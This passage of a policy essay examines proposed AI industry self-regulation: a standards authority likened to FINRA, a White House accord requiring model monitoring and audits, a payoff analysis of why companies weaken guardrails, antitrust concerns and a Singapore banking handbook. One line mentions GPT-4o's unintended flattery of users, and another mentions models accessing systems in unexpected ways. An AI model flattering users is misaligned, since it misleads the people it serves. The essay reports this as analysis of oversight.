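| FINRA | Most brokerage firms that deal with the public | SEC | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
| Hassabis's July proposal | Nobody at first | Federal government | Possible exclusion from the US market, at a later stage |
| Standards authority, as reported in September | Undecided | None | Not set out |

The reported plan keeps FINRA's industry funding and professional standards but so far leaves out its public supervisor, and membership is not yet compulsory. If the authority found that a model could help someone make a pathogen and the developer released it anyway, the authority might be able to withdraw a certificate, but the developer could then leave and keep selling the model. Losing a certificate would matter more if large customers or insurers chose to require one.

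The authority would also involve far fewer companies than FINRA. FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can easily stop a rule it dislikes, but any one of the authority's three founding companies could threaten to leave.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee this work.

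Trump called the accord "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord creates no legal requirement, penalties or supervising agency. The accord also does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law" in Emirates 24/7's *Silicon Valley AI founders back Trump's self-policing AI safety plan*.

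The accord became a little firmer on 3 December, when administration officials met the companies and the White House announced some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes its statement:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies should form their internal teams, hire external auditors, and announce a process for introducing controls on their models.
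- By 31 January 2027, they should have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and their board committees should aim to have met to review compliance.

These deadlines are useful because outsiders can at least check whether a company has hired an auditor. But the word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards, so six companies could meet the January deadline with six different minimums.

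The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. The December statement also mentions models that access systems "in unexpected ways". Neither sets a rule on hate speech, sexual images or conversations about self-harm. The accord has a general clause about technology behaving "as intended", which could apply more broadly. Read literally, the clause would cover GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI didn't intend, but not an erotic story from a chatbot whose provider allows erotica.

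The plans for the standards authority have much the same gap. A chatbot that encouraged a teenager to hide suicidal thoughts from her parents would probably pass every test Hassabis described. Tests for help with biological weapons would overlap with one of the output restrictions providers already share. The authority would reportedly also clarify how companies carry out their earlier voluntary safety commitments. Those might include the 2024 child-safety commitments, which all three companies signed, though none of the reports mentions them.

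### Why companies would agree and then cheat

A company that is stricter than its rivals loses some customers to them. It may still want strict rules for everyone, because one company's scandal can damage trust in all of them. Suppose two companies would each earn 100 if guardrails cost nothing and nothing went wrong. Strict guardrails cost a company 10 in lost business. Each company with lax guardrails costs both companies 8, through lost trust and the risk of harsh new laws.

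| | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings of a strict company | 90 | 82 |
| Earnings of a lax company | 92 | 84 |

Whatever its rival does, a company earns 2 more by being lax. If both are lax, each earns 84 instead of the 90 it would earn if both were strict. This explains how executives can sincerely ask for common rules and still weaken their own guardrails. A promise alone doesn't change these payoffs, but an expected penalty of more than 2 would make being lax less profitable than being strict. If auditors caught only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to be more than 4.

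The result depends on what the restriction covers. If a lax company lost 15 of its own earnings, through prosecution or disgrace, it would be strict without any agreement. Sexual images of children are close to that case. With erotica for adults, a provider may gain customers and see no offsetting harm, so it has no reason to want a common ban. An authority is most useful for the restrictions in between, where companies want a common rule but each is tempted to break it.

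The 30-day review creates a similar temptation. Robinson said that new generations of models now arrive weeks apart. A company that waited a month could therefore see a rival release something better, and it would be most tempted to skip a voluntary review when competition was fiercest. A company that stayed out could still benefit from the public's greater trust in AI without paying for the tests or waiting for the results. Hassabis's later stage would remove much of this problem, because every frontier developer selling in the United States would have to pass the tests.

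### Models that anyone can download

Hassabis wanted his rules to apply to frontier models whether or not their developers released the weights. That makes sense, because review before release matters most when the developer can't fix the copies people have downloaded.

But a rule about access to the American market would be hard to apply to these models. The government could stop a company from building a product on an unapproved model, but would struggle to stop someone from downloading one from a foreign website and running it at home.

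The limit to "frontier" models is a bigger obstacle for most output restrictions. Someone who wants a fake nude of a colleague, or a page of racist jokes, doesn't need a frontier model. Many nudifiers and older downloadable models would therefore fall below the threshold, and Hassabis exempted smaller models from startups and universities. This exemption is sensible for tests of advanced hacking, but it would leave a large gap in a baseline for ordinary chatbots and image generators.

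An agreement could also make downloadable models more attractive. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all refused a popular but harmless kind of request, more people would have a reason to switch to a downloadable model, and those who did would lose the provider's other guardrails too. This is a good reason to keep a common list short, but a weaker reason not to have one, since most people never install a model themselves.

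### Antitrust law and the charge of a cartel

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal. They usually judge technical standards more leniently, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

Good intentions are only a partial defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978, engineers defended a professional rule against competing on price by telling the Supreme Court that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the idea that competition itself was too dangerous to allow. In 1988, it heard a case in which makers of steel conduit had packed a standards meeting with their own voters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. One of the manufacturers was sued, and the Court refused to give it immunity from antitrust law.

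These cases suggest that the authority's possible activities carry very different risks. Publishing a test for companies to use as they like should be fairly safe. A joint promise not to offer legal erotic fiction would be harder to defend, because competitors would be agreeing to withhold a lawful product. Coordinating a slowdown in development, which Hassabis suggested the authority might do, looks riskiest because it comes close to an agreement to limit output.

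Public supervision would also help here. In 1975, the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions were exempt from antitrust law because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. A standards authority without a government supervisor couldn't rely on that argument. An executive order might not be enough either, because the exchange's protection came from a statute.

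Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails. His complaint is about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

A rule can favour large companies even if it applies equally to everyone. Suppose tests, auditors and extra staff cost $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $200 million would spend 10%. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece, makes a similar argument about the White House accord, whose signatories already have most of the teams and committees the accord describes. It also reports that Andrew Ferguson sees the safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors. Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces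 antitrust law.

Hassabis's July proposal partly addresses this concern by exempting smaller models and giving open-source representatives seats on the board. But Cohere could still lose business if customers came to expect a certificate it didn't have, and the founding companies would help decide which models counted as frontier models. Charging fees that rise with revenue and allowing appeals to someone outside the industry would make the rules fairer.

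"Cartel" is too strong a word for the plan so far, because a cartel raises prices or restricts supply, and a shared test of whether models help with nerve agents does neither. But Gomez is right about who writes the rules, and his company, Cohere, has shown that it doesn't object to common standards as such. In November, it signed the Paris call for AI safety and security alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories agreed to some independent testing and common technical standards. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

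### A baseline for ten banks

Companies in a single regulated industry may find it easier to agree. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) came from a working group of ten banks, including DBS, HSBC and JPMorgan Chase. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates them, supported the work. The banks compared more than thirty uses of generative AI and sorted them into seven categories, such as coding, translation and summarising documents. They then chose ten common risks to address, including invented facts, toxic or offensive output, and the lack of a way for people harmed by an output to seek a remedy.

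The handbook's method starts with how a model will be used, identifies the risks of that use and then matches guardrails to them. If a bank uses a language model to summarise loan applications, an invented income figure is a serious danger, so the bank might check every number against the original and have an employee read the summary. A tool that makes marketing images needs a filter for offensive content more than a check on numbers. Each bank selects guardrails according to its own level of risk, so ten banks could follow the handbook and still block somewhat different outputs.

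The banks had a much easier task than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because customers rarely ask a bank for erotica or campaign emails, and banks don't compete by offering assistants that insult users. The banks also have a public supervisor, which the AI companies' plan lacks. The regulator describes the handbook as part of an industry "self-help effort", but it can question a bank about its controls whether or not the bank has followed the handbook.

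Schools and hospitals could copy this approach, since they also have regulators who know their work. But it would mostly bind deployers, and the bank's guardrails would not apply if a customer asked a general chatbot the same question.
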